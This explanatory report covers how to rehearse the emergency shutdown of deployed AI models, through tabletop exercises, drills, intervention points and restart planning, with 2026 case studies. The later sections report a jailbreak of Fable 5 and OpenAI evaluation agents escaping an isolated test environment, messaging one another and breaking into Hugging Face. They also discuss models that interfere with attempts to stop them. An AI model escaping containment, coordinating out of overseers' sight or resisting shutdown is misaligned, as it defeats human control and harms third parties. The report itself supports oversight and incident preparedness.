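# Rehearsing the Emergency Shutdown of Deployed AI Systems: Drills and Tabletop Exercises

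## What an emergency shutdown is and what it means to rehearse one

An emergency shutdown of an AI system completely stops a model already in use, at short notice, to prevent or limit harm. Journalists and legislators usually call the means of doing this a kill switch. Heavy industry has an established equivalent in the safety systems that halt processes at refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous, as *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out. The problem became practical for AI on 12 June 2026, when US officials gave Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, 90 minutes to take down two new models, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Users lost access about nine hours after the officials' call.

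Rehearsing a shutdown means discussing or practicing its steps before an emergency requires them. The UK Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) states that a plan cannot be considered reliable until people have exercised it and shown it to be workable, and this applies to shutdown plans as it does to any emergency plan. How much an exercise shows depends on which parts of the shutdown people go through, and identifying those parts requires knowing what there is to stop.

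### What is running when a model is deployed

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The file does nothing until a company loads it onto servers with specialised chips, which take in a user's text and calculate a reply. A popular model has too many users for one machine, so it runs as many identical copies, often in several data centres, with software that spreads incoming requests among them. Fable 5, one of the two models in the June order, had reached "hundreds of millions of people" by the time of Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

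Some users reach the model through the company's own app. Others reach it through a programming interface, or API, which is a set of network addresses where other companies' software sends requests. Each request includes a key that identifies the paying customer. The developer trains the model, and the deployer runs it or builds it into its own service. One company may be both, but often they are separate companies. A patient who books an appointment through a hospital's chatbot may not know which company's model the chatbot uses.

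Customers can also reach a model through large cloud providers, which sell access to other companies' models from their own data centres and through their own customer accounts. A developer that closes its own API may therefore still need the cloud provider to cut off access. If the developer has published the weights for download, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and closing the API does not affect those copies.

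An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and turns its output into actions, such as running commands, sending email or buying things. It usually holds credentials, meaning passwords or digital tokens that let it into other systems. Cutting off the model stops the agent from getting new instructions, but it does not cancel a payment already in the queue or a job the agent has scheduled, and the credentials stay valid until somebody revokes them.

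A deployed AI system consists of the model on its servers and the software around it. Feldgoise and colleagues observe that people can intervene at many levels, from the power supply to the network to the software, and that whoever has technical control at a given level may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Many interventions, such as blocking some users, slowing the output or switching off one tool, restrict the system without shutting it down. A partial restriction may be enough to deal with a malicious customer of a commercial model. An agent that has escaped its contained environment without the deployer's knowledge may call for several broader measures at once and more coordination.

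### Five steps and one clock

Experts seem to disagree about how hard it is to stop such a system. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI says a factory has "one big switch", but he regards the idea as closer to an aspiration than a reality for AI. In the same article, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable. Both can be right, because unplugging the cable is only one part of stopping the system. The whole process is easier to understand as five steps.

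1. **Notice.** A person or a monitoring program recognises a sign of danger: an odd pattern in the logs, a customer's complaint, a call from a government.
2. **Decide.** Someone orders the shutdown. This goes fastest where a named person has stop authority, a right settled in advance to give the order without asking anyone else.
3. **Carry out.** Engineers, and any outside companies with control over part of the system, operate the switches.
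4. **Confirm.** Somebody checks that no copy of the model still answers and that no agent is still at work. A screen that reads "disabled" may show only that the command went out.
5. **Restore.** The company brings the system back once that is safe. In the meantime customers depend on a fallback, which may be an older model, another supplier or a manual procedure.

Feldgoise and colleagues make nearly the same division from a policy perspective. They write that whoever issues a shutdown order may need to know where the incident originates, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. Their list omits restoration, which is a real gap because restoring a system can take far longer than stopping it, and the prospect of a long outage affects the decision to shut down. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's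 two models came back after about two weeks.

The first four steps make up the time to stop:

*time to stop = time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out + time to confirm*

Shutdown time is measured from the first sign of danger, even if nobody has noticed it yet, until someone confirms that the system has stopped running. A shutdown is good enough only if this time is shorter than the time serious harm takes to build up, measured from the same moment. Shutdown time doesn't include restoration because the danger from the running system has passed by then.

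Suppose an agent starts copying customer records to an outside address at 2:00 a.m., and a monitoring program raises an alert. An engineer reads it at 2:40. A manager orders the shutdown at 4:10, the switches take five minutes, and checking every copy of the agent takes another 25. These delays add up to a stopping time of 160 minutes. If the agent needs three hours to reach the sensitive records, the company stops it with 20 minutes to spare. If it needs one hour, the records are gone at 3:00, while the manager is still deciding. An instantaneous switch would save five minutes and change neither outcome.

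The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows beforehand how quickly harm will build up, and the rate differs between a chatbot that gives bad advice and an agent with access to a bank account. The time to stop also varies. An average taken over weekday afternoons is a poor guide to a holiday night when the one engineer who understands the switch is away, and harm gets through when the stop is slow. Confirmation matters more than it may seem, because if the check fails, staff have to carry out the stop again, which adds the same minutes to the total a second time.

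### The ladder of exercises

In the United States, emergency planners' standard terms for rehearsals come from the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the Department of Homeland Security's exercise doctrine. HSEEP separates discussion-based exercises, in which people talk, from operations-based exercises, in which people respond in real time. Five of its exercise types form a rough progression. It also includes the workshop, in which a group writes a plan, and the game, in which players or teams make decisions under set rules. The right-hand column below applies the definitions to an AI shutdown.

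| Exercise | What participants do | Steps of a shutdown it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Hear a presentation of plans, procedures and authorities | None |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through their response to an invented emergency | Decide, in discussion; gaps in the plan for the other steps |
| Drill | Perform a single function, usually within one organisation | Whichever one they perform, most often carry out or confirm |
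| Functional exercise | Manage an invented emergency in real time, usually without moving people or equipment | Notice and decide |
| Full-scale exercise | Respond with real people and equipment, across several organisations | All five |

A seminar tests nothing, but it is useful because engineers who do not know that stop authority exists will not use it. A tabletop exercise goes further by making participants say aloud what they would do next, and they tend to discover that two of them believe they are in charge, or that neither does. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), distinguishes a basic tabletop, whose scenario stays constant, from a more advanced one, in which new messages keep changing the situation. The advanced version comes closer to the pressure of a real decision. In both, however, a participant can say "we would cut off the API within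 five minutes" and the discussion moves on without anyone cutting it off.

In a drill, unlike a tabletop, people carry out steps of the shutdown. Engineers might revoke every customer key on a test copy of the service while a colleague times them, and HSEEP doctrine calls for measuring the result against an established standard. But a drill covers only part of the response. It typically begins when somebody reads out the order to stop, so it leaves out the time needed to notice the problem and decide to shut down. In the invented case above, those two steps took 130 of the 160 minutes.

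Functional exercises are roughly the opposite. Controllers feed in events from a prepared list, and managers respond in real time. At an AI company, this could mean that false alerts appear on the real monitoring screens, an executive must decide within the hour, and an engineer only pretends to throw the switch. The exercise therefore doesn't show whether the switch would have worked. Only a full-scale exercise takes the developer, the cloud reseller and the large customers through one continuous stop, from the first alert to the fallback and back to normal service, so only it measures how long the whole stop takes. It is also the most expensive type. If the participants stop a replica, no customer loses service, so the decision has much less serious consequences for them than a real one would.

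The term "live drill" is broader than the doctrine's "drill". It covers any exercise in which people carry out the procedure on real or realistic equipment against the clock, including full-scale exercises. An organisation need not run the types of exercise in a fixed order. Under the doctrine, exercises should grow more complex over time, but the progression is not always linear. A company that understands its shutdown switch well but has unclear lines of authority could sensibly run a drill before a tabletop. Every type of exercise can end in an after-action report, which records what went wrong and who must fix it by when. A report that lists no problems is a bad sign. The Cabinet Office warns that an exercise which demonstrates a perfect plan has probably wasted the chance to test something else.

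Any of these exercises can be announced or no-notice. Announced exercises suit procedures that staff have just learned, according to *How to Prepare for Drills* (2010) from ASIS International, the association of security professionals, and they guarantee that the important people are present. That guarantee is partly a drawback for a shutdown drill, which should also test whether those people can be found. An announced exercise also gives no usable figure for how long people take to notice an alarm, because they are expecting it. In a no-notice drill, the participants know neither the time nor the scenario. As a compromise, ASIS International describes announcing only a period within which the drill will take place.

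No-notice exercises are routine in at least one hazardous industry. BSEE, the US regulator of offshore drilling, uses them to evaluate whether companies can deploy equipment and staff to a hypothetical oil spill, and *ALCOAST 019/26* (2026) calls them a cornerstone of the US Coast Guard's cycle of spill exercises. They reveal problems that a discussion would not. POGO, a watchdog group, cites a report on such exercises in which participants in an unannounced equipment deployment ran into shallow water they had not expected. The same report mentions "over-coaching" in some exercises, which can also undermine a test, even when the organisers mean to help.

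### A switch that exists, a switch that works, a switch that people would use

In public debate about AI shutdown, people conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that a switch exists, that it works, and that people would use it in time.

*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports President Trump's assurance that we "always have something to stop them". That assurance is only that a control exists, which a company can support by pointing to the control and explaining what it disconnects. Drills are a good way to show that the control also works, which requires someone to operate it on the real system or a faithful copy, check every route by which the model can still act, and repeat the test when the system changes.

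The hardest claim to get evidence for is that people and organisations would use the switch in time. Nitzberg told Hall that those in charge may have to judge whether a stop is warranted before they have all the information. Vermeer, in the same article, says that even where a switch is trivial to build, companies have little incentive to use it because a shutdown would hurt their operations and competitive position. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School emphasises policies that companies settle in advance. Public proposals still mostly lack such policies, if Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, is right that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown and when that would be justified. Tabletop and functional exercises, especially those held without notice, can provide some evidence of whether people would act in time, but they cannot reproduce the fear of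 halting a profitable service over what may be a false alarm.

Suppose a retailer has an AI agent that answers complaints and issues refunds. The operations screen has a button marked "disable agent". Engineers installed it when every request went through one data centre, and it does not stop the agent in the second one they have since added. This is a hidden fault, which shows only when somebody tests the emergency equipment or needs it. At 2 a.m. one Sunday, the agent starts refunding orders that no customer has returned. The engineer on call sees the payments within ten minutes, opens the instructions and finds that only the head of operations, who is on a long flight, may order a stop. The engineer would have to answer for a lost day of trade if the alarm proved false, so he or she waits until seven, gets the order and presses the button, but half of the refunds continue because they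 go through the second data centre.

A tabletop exercise would probably have exposed the problem with the approval rule, because someone would have asked what happens when the head of operations is away. It would have exposed the second data centre only if a participant happened to remember it. In a drill, engineers who pressed the button and then checked for refunds would have found that fault in minutes, but they would not have discovered the problem with the approval rule.

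## How a deployed model is stopped

The retailer in that example had only one button to test, but a commercial model can be interrupted at many more points. Feldgoise and colleagues sort these points into levels and call the people or companies with technical control at each level its "intervention owners". They note that every level offers a range of actions, from targeted to broad. For example, the owner of a network can temporarily block a single address or cut the connections between many. They intend the levels only as an approximate description of the technology.

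The table applies their scheme to a model that a developer sells through an API. The times are rough estimates for an owner who has prepared the control and has someone on duty who knows how to use it.

| Point of intervention | Who holds it | How fast it acts | What else it stops | Live testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and keys | Developer or deployer | Seconds to minutes | Everything the customer built on that key | Easy, on a test account |
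| API | Developer | Minutes | All outside customers of the model | On a replica, or briefly on a small share of traffic |
| Serving software | Whoever runs the servers | Minutes | All use of the model, including the company's own | One group of servers at a time |
| Agents' credentials and jobs | Deployer, plus the owner of every system the agent can enter | Seconds for one credential, hours for all of them | Other programs that share the credential | Easy, with a harmless test agent |
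| Copies at cloud resellers | Cloud provider | Minutes to hours | The reseller's own customers | Only with the reseller's help |
| Network connections | Data-centre operator and internet carriers | Minutes for one link, far longer for every path | Other services on the same links | One link at a time, if a spare exists |
| Chips | Data-centre operator | Seconds to minutes | Other work on the same chips | One rack at a time |
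| Data-centre power | Operator on site, utility outside | Minutes on site, perhaps far too long from outside | Everything in the building | Rarely practical for a whole site |

### Controls in software

Revoking a customer's key is the narrowest action in the table. The API checks the key on every request, so a revoked key stops working once every server that checks keys has the updated list. Many services save time by keeping a local copy of the list for a few minutes, and the key still works until that copy expires. The model may also finish a reply it has already begun. Against a malicious customer, Feldgoise and colleagues also mention filtering the customer's internet address or blocking the harness, the program used to run a model as an agent.

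Closing the API shuts out all outside customers at once, but the model stays loaded on its servers. The company's own app and its staff's tools may still reach those servers by other routes. An engineer who sends one request to the public address and gets an error has checked only one route. The check has to cover every route, so someone must keep a list of them and update it whenever the service changes.

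On the servers, engineers can unload the model. Large services run management software that keeps a set number of copies running and starts a new one whenever a copy fails. The software treats a copy that an engineer switches off as a failure and replaces it, so engineers have to set the target number to zero instead of switching copies off one by one. People easily forget this in the middle of the night, but a drill on a replica exposes the mistake within minutes.

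Agents need separate shutdown steps because their credentials and scheduled jobs remain after the connection to the model is cut. Some companies now sell controls for this. Scribner describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. But a deployer can revoke only the credentials it knows about, and an agent that has worked for months in a dozen systems may have accumulated some that nobody recorded. A team can test whether known credentials are revoked and scheduled jobs are stopped by giving a harmless agent a few credentials and a job, stopping the agent, then trying each credential and waiting to see whether the job runs. To find unknown credentials, staff have to search the other systems' access logs, which is slow work to start in an emergency.

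### Controls that other companies hold

A cloud reseller can usually switch off a model as quickly as the developer can. Most of the delay comes from finding the right person at the reseller and persuading them that the request is genuine. Licensing arrangements can leave the developer with even less control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, retrains it for its own purposes and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation centre, a building where many firms keep servers. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no operational control over the altered agent or the hardware. Even a perfect shutdown drill at the developer would not help in this case.

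Contracts can close part of the gap. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends that developers agree with customers in advance that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model, and that cloud partners adopt the same procedures. A contract obliges the reseller to act, but doesn't ensure that its night staff know about the clause, which a joint drill can test.

Disconnecting a model from the network leaves it running but cuts it off from users and the systems it acts on. This can be quick inside one company's building. Colgan and colleagues explain that disconnecting it from outside means reaching the colocation operator, the carriers that take traffic between networks and the exchanges where networks meet, and that missing a single path can leave the model connected. They also consider the legal powers to compel these firms ill-suited, untested or both.

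At the chip level, an operator can disconnect anything from one processor to a full data centre. Governments are also interested in this level because chips are physical and hard to make. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) give a high readiness rating to restrictions that people apply at the data centre, including switches that disable chips, meaning that no technological hurdle remains. They give a low rating to enforcement mechanisms inside the chips, meaning that these lack working prototypes or that important details are undefined. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed a chip which runs only with a valid licence, is more optimistic. According to Scribner, it holds that versions of the technology exist and need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them. The disagreement hardly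 matters to a company planning a drill this year, because it can practise only with the data-centre controls.

### Cutting the power

Many people think of cutting the power as the last resort for stopping an AI system. In a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues asked whether US authorities could order this. They arrange the possible responses on a six-rung ladder: monitoring, voluntary disconnection and revocation of credentials, shutdown by the developer, shutdown by the data-centre operator, compelled disconnection from the network, and disconnection from the electrical grid. They put grid disconnection last because it is the least precise and costliest response.

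*Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (Heatmap News, 2026) considers a moderately dangerous AI system on hardware that officials can identify, with no developer able to shut down the software. It leaves aside a civilisational emergency, in which officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. On whether officials could cut the power, it concludes that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Grid rules make no provision for suddenly disconnecting an industrial facility in this kind of emergency, according to the article, and their drafters did not foresee that events inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but perhaps too late. This is a reading of the law, and a judge or a utility might move faster than the statutes suggest if hospitals were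 at risk, but a plan that depends on such improvisation is weak.

The Brown paper identifies five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty locating the hardware, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. The hardware is hard to locate because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than training centres.

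Backup power is the most concrete of these obstacles. Data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running when the grid fails, and Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which this equipment did so. In July 2024, a transmission line failure in Virginia, which has a dense cluster of data centres, led 60 of them to switch to their generators at the same time. Their combined load was 1,500 megawatts, according to a North American Electric Reliability Corporation incident report described by Quartz (2026). In a later event, 3.1 gigawatts moved to backup in about 30 seconds, according to ZURB. Both events caused trouble for grid operators, but the data centres still had power. After a substation fire in 2025, data centres in Loudoun County used backup power for several days, according to the state's environment agency, which Gottlieb cites in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*.

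American officials have emergency powers over the electricity that data centres use, but they have used them to free up power for other customers rather than to stop a model. During a winter storm in early 2026, the energy secretary authorised grid operators to tell data centres to turn on their backup generators (Fortune, 2026). *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reported that an order in October again allowed "large-load customers" to be moved to backup power. A model in one of these data centres would go on answering because the building would still have electricity.

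Some new sites will hardly depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that plan to use on-site generation as their main supply. Even losing that supply may not stop the servers. When a small off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours, it ran on diesel generators.

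The data-centre operator is best placed to cut the power because it controls the grid feed, the batteries and the generators. Colgan and colleagues warn that the operator may be unwilling or unreachable. Getting a court order to overcome a refusal takes time. A drill can check whether anyone is reachable by phoning the operator at 3 a.m. Operators already practise for a loss of grid power, but those drills test whether the backup keeps the servers running. To practise an emergency shutdown, they would have to switch off the backup as well, on a small part of the site that has no customers.

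### Matching the response to the danger

Because the broader controls hurt more people, a company needs several responses and some way of choosing between them. O'Brien and colleagues set out such a range in 2023, borrowing from the way security teams handle computer break-ins. They call the responses "deployment corrections" and divide them into five classes:

1. User-based restrictions: block particular people or groups, or keep access only for an approved list.
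2. Access frequency limits: cap how many requests a user may send, how many calls to other software the model may make, or how many applications may use it.
3. Capability or feature restrictions: filter dangerous output, shorten the text the model can take into account, or limit how far it can act on its own.
4. Use case restrictions: forbid high-stakes applications, or take away tools such as web browsing.
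5. Shutdown: withdraw the model from the market, cut power to the machines that run it, destroy it, or forbid its return until an independent review.

The first four classes are partial restrictions. Withdrawing the model or cutting its power is a full emergency shutdown, and a ban on its return applies afterwards. A company can combine these measures and trigger them manually or automatically. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers where harm develops fast, and manual ones where monitoring has missed the problem or the choice needs careful thought. The idea of a graded response has since reached Congress in the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026), the Act would require developers to throttle, suspend or shut down dangerous systems.

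The paper describes two hypothetical cases, one ending in a partial restriction and the other in a full withdrawal. In the first, customers use a model's generous request limit to run large numbers of agents, some of which join a campaign to destabilise a small country. The developer lowers the limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. In the second, attackers get a model to give out dangerous biological information faster than the developer can repair its filters. The developer considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model completely. An exercise that lets managers exempt approved customers should also make them judge whether the restriction would hold, since otherwise they will tend to choose the less disruptive measure and count the problem as solved.

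*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) presents a newer scheme that covers only catastrophic loss of control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It separates accidental incidents from adversarial ones. In an accidental incident, such as trading programs reacting to one another faster than people can follow, nothing is working against the responders. The adversarial category is included because a model may interfere with attempts to stop it. The scheme matches the response to the severity of the incident.

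| Severity | Scale of the response | Accidental incident | Adversarial incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Local, up to one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a human must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| Class 1 | Notable limits on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international coordination |
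| Class 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production |

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents. These are automatic controls that act at a preset threshold and allow a quick reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. If a breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. Adversarial incidents call for deliberate steps of increasing severity. Each step is approved by a higher authority than the last and stays in force until somebody has verified that the threat is gone.

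The distinction is sensible, but it is hard for the people on duty to apply. A burst of strange activity may look the same whatever its cause, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework. Responders who mistake an accident for an adversary prolong the outage, while those who make the opposite mistake may reset the system while the danger remains. In some exercise scenarios, the cause should stay unclear until after the first decision.

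OpenAI's approach falls between automatic and deliberate action. Scribner reports that when the company's monitoring raises an alert about an agent, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says it aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, which would remove the half-hour delay but also remove the person who might recognise a false alarm.

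### Copies beyond reach and customers who depend on the service

Every control described so far must be held by the responders or by someone they can persuade or compel. That condition fails once a developer publishes a model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because its restrictions are largely unenforceable on them. The developer can take down the download page and ask hosting companies to stop serving the model, but it cannot recall the copies people already have. Stolen weights create the same problem. Models that run only on particular hardware would help, but Barnett and colleagues give that idea their lowest readiness rating.

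A business that runs downloaded weights on its own servers holds most of the controls and can stop its copy without calling anyone, so it can rehearse a shutdown properly. Its drill provides no evidence about other copies. The developer of an open model can rehearse warning the public and helping users protect themselves, but it should not call this a shutdown drill.

Stopping a model, where that is possible, harms people who depend on the service. O'Brien and colleagues recall that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Few customers had built anything on either, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as dependence grows. They warn that in some industries a shutdown could kill people or do serious economic damage. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky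 (2026) write that AI is becoming integral to the core functions of US critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. McEachran says businesses need a plan for a shutdown, which could disrupt daily work around the world.

The harm a shutdown causes also affects how long it takes to stop the model. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorise a drastic measure if they know that the harm it causes will be manageable. By that reasoning, customers' preparations help the developer decide sooner. A manager who knows that the hospitals on the customer list can work without the model for a day has less reason to wait another hour for more evidence.

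### Fallback and restart

The quickest fallback is usually an older model from the same developer, since customers can often switch to it by changing one setting. But the older model may have the same defect, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may have to withdraw earlier versions too when it is unclear whether reverting to them would solve the problem. Another supplier's model avoids that risk, but it may handle the customer's instructions differently, and the supplier may run short of capacity if thousands of businesses switch in the same hour.

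Of the fallbacks, manual work depends least on AI companies, but it is the easiest to overestimate. Suppose a hospital's chatbot handles 900 booking requests a day. At six minutes each, receptionists would need 90 hours a day to do the same work. Three receptionists working seven and a half hours each could do a quarter of it, and only if they did nothing else. In a tabletop exercise, "the front desk takes over" sounds like a complete answer. If the hospital switches the chatbot off for one announced morning, staff can see from the queue how much of the work the desk can handle and decide which bookings come first.

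In O'Brien and colleagues' case involving dangerous biological information, the developer contacts safety-critical customers first and moves them to less capable systems or human operators. To do that quickly, it needs a current list of those customers and a fallback already agreed with each one. Both are easy to check in a drill by calling five customers on the list and asking what they would do if the model became unavailable in ten minutes.

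Restarting requires a separate decision. The same fictional company uses the attackers' model to train its detection systems, tests whether the repair works, and possibly has outsiders certify the results before restoring service. In the case of the agents and the request limit, the developer takes several months to identify the culprits and tighten its controls before it lifts the restriction. Gruetzemacher stresses that a company that ends the containment without removing the threat faces the same danger again. After a circuit-breaker is triggered, systems should restart in a safe mode, a limited state for diagnosis, and stay there until someone has verified that the danger is over.

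When a popular service restarts, customers' programs may all reconnect at once and resend hours of failed requests. Agents may also resume jobs from before the stop, such as a batch of payments that staff have since made by hand. Engineers can reduce both risks by clearing the queues and admitting a small share of users first, and they can practise this on a replica at the end of every shutdown drill.

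Restarting a model should probably require more approval than stopping it. A mistaken stop interrupts service for some hours, whereas a mistaken restart exposes everyone to the original danger again. The decision to restart also comes when customers are complaining and staff badly want the incident to be over. A company can let one engineer order a shutdown but require two people, one of them from outside the product team, to approve the restart, using conditions they wrote down before any emergency.

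## What happened when models had to be stopped in 2026

Enough dates are public to follow three of the 2026 stops through the five steps. In June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users. In July, OpenAI stopped a group of models that had broken into another company's systems during internal testing. In September, Anthropic ended an automated test in which a model had sent a false tip to the police. Only the June withdrawal took a product away from customers. The two internal cases are useful because staff had to notice the problem, decide what to do and switch off the activity much as they would with a deployed AI system, and because OpenAI published some of its times to the minute.

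### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June as a safer version of Mythos, whose hacking skills it considered too dangerous for the general public. Researchers at Amazon, a large cloud provider and one of Anthropic's main investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on 11 June.

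The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern Time the next day. Accounts differ on what it asked for. An Anthropic source in Axios' *Anthropic's Fable 5 scramble* (2026) says the government told the company to roll back both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Herrera and Nolan write that it told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or remove the models. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei that the issue had to be resolved quickly and that a letter imposing export controls would follow.

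The wording matters because a company told to "fix this" starts a technical investigation, while one told to "take it down" starts a shutdown. Anthropic investigated, and its source told Axios that the company immediately tried to understand the threat so that it could repair the fault. In Axios' *They screwed us*, a source familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic's first position was that the issue was not real and that it would do nothing, while a source close to the company denies that it refused to resolve the issue.

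The 90-minute deadline passed at about 2:30 p.m. with both models still running. Lutnick's letter arrived just after 5 p.m., according to Herrera and Nolan, or at about 5:30, according to Axios. Amodei realised that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline and called Lutnick back that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. More than four hours after the first call, the head of the company was still finding out what the government wanted. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

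Lutnick's letter ordered only a partial restriction. It required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Under the "deemed export" standard, giving a foreign national access to a model counts as exporting it, even if that person is in the United States. But Herrera and Nolan found that Anthropic had no effective way to verify its users' nationality, and Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS that the company said it could comply only by cutting off everyone.

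Anthropic could restrict access more narrowly when it knew whom to cut off. A few weeks earlier, the government had asked it to end one global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic says that it did so quickly. A known customer can be blocked by account name, but blocking all foreign nationals required knowing each user's nationality, which Anthropic had never collected. A simple drill can reveal this kind of gap. The organiser names a group, such as all users in one country or industry, and asks engineers to cut off only that group on a test copy of the service. If they cannot, carrying out the plan's partial restriction would mean shutting the service down for everyone.

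The letter came roughly halfway through the nine hours between the call and the loss of access. Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan say when Amodei ordered the withdrawal, so the published times don't show how long the decision took or how long it took to carry out. If engineers waited for the letter, shutting off access took at most about five hours, and it may have taken a few minutes after a long argument. The whole process probably took more than 24 hours, counted from Jassy's conversation with Bessent the day before.

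Whether that was fast enough depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was, and many experts thought officials had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the kind of questions defenders normally ask. By Sunday evening, more than 40 people had signed a letter of protest arguing that the order took the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". A manager who doubts the danger has good reason to use all the time available, which may explain much of the time taken that afternoon.

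Customers lost access to the models on a Friday night. Some had been using Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers could find them. The order covered only the two new models, so customers could still use older, less capable Claude models. Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan give a separate time for the cloud providers that resell Anthropic's models, or describe anyone checking that every route to the models was closed. The reported time of 10 p.m. is therefore when users lost access, and it doesn't confirm that the shutdown was complete.

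Restoring access took far longer. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already resolved the problem, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. The National Security Agency and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged the changes inadequate, so Anthropic made more. Agency heads approved them one by one, and the models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. A company that rehearses a restart with only its own staff would practise little of this, because outsiders set the conditions and decided when Anthropic had met them.

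### OpenAI's evaluation runs

OpenAI's case began during ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The company had meant to isolate the test environment from the internet, but agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model drove most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, without the safeguards of the public version. No OpenAI customer lost a service.

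The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August allows an unusually full timeline. Clock times are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

| Date | Event | Step |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and forbidden internet access | Notice |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | Notice, decide |
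| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that an internal software service is compromised and take it offline | Notice, decide, carry out in part |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | Restore |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in, without knowing who was behind it | |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool flags unusual use of internal accounts | Notice |
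| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | Carry out |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and blocks new runs | Carry out |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the research model's family has stopped | Confirm |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives | Carry out |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more copy from the same family | Confirm, again |

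The team that saw the warning signs in late May did not share them with anyone outside the team. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. By then, people at OpenAI had seen the warning signs at least twice.

On 27 June, responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and to agents that were leaving messages for one another, but the on-call staff still advised that the run could continue. OpenAI does not explain the advice. A plausible reason is that people running a hacking test expect alerts that look like hacking. Staff saw the alert but misjudged it, so a more sensitive alarm might not have changed their advice.

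The repair on 5 July fixed the service but did not address the agents' behaviour. Responders opened an incident at 19:50 and had a rebuilt version of the service online by 01:16 the next morning, which was quick for an outage. They also revoked credentials and blocked the weakness they had found. But after the evaluations resumed on 7 July, the agents soon found other ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. Gruetzemacher's warning about ending containment before removing the threat fits this restart. The responders had confirmed that the service was healthy, but this did not show that it was safe to run the agents again.

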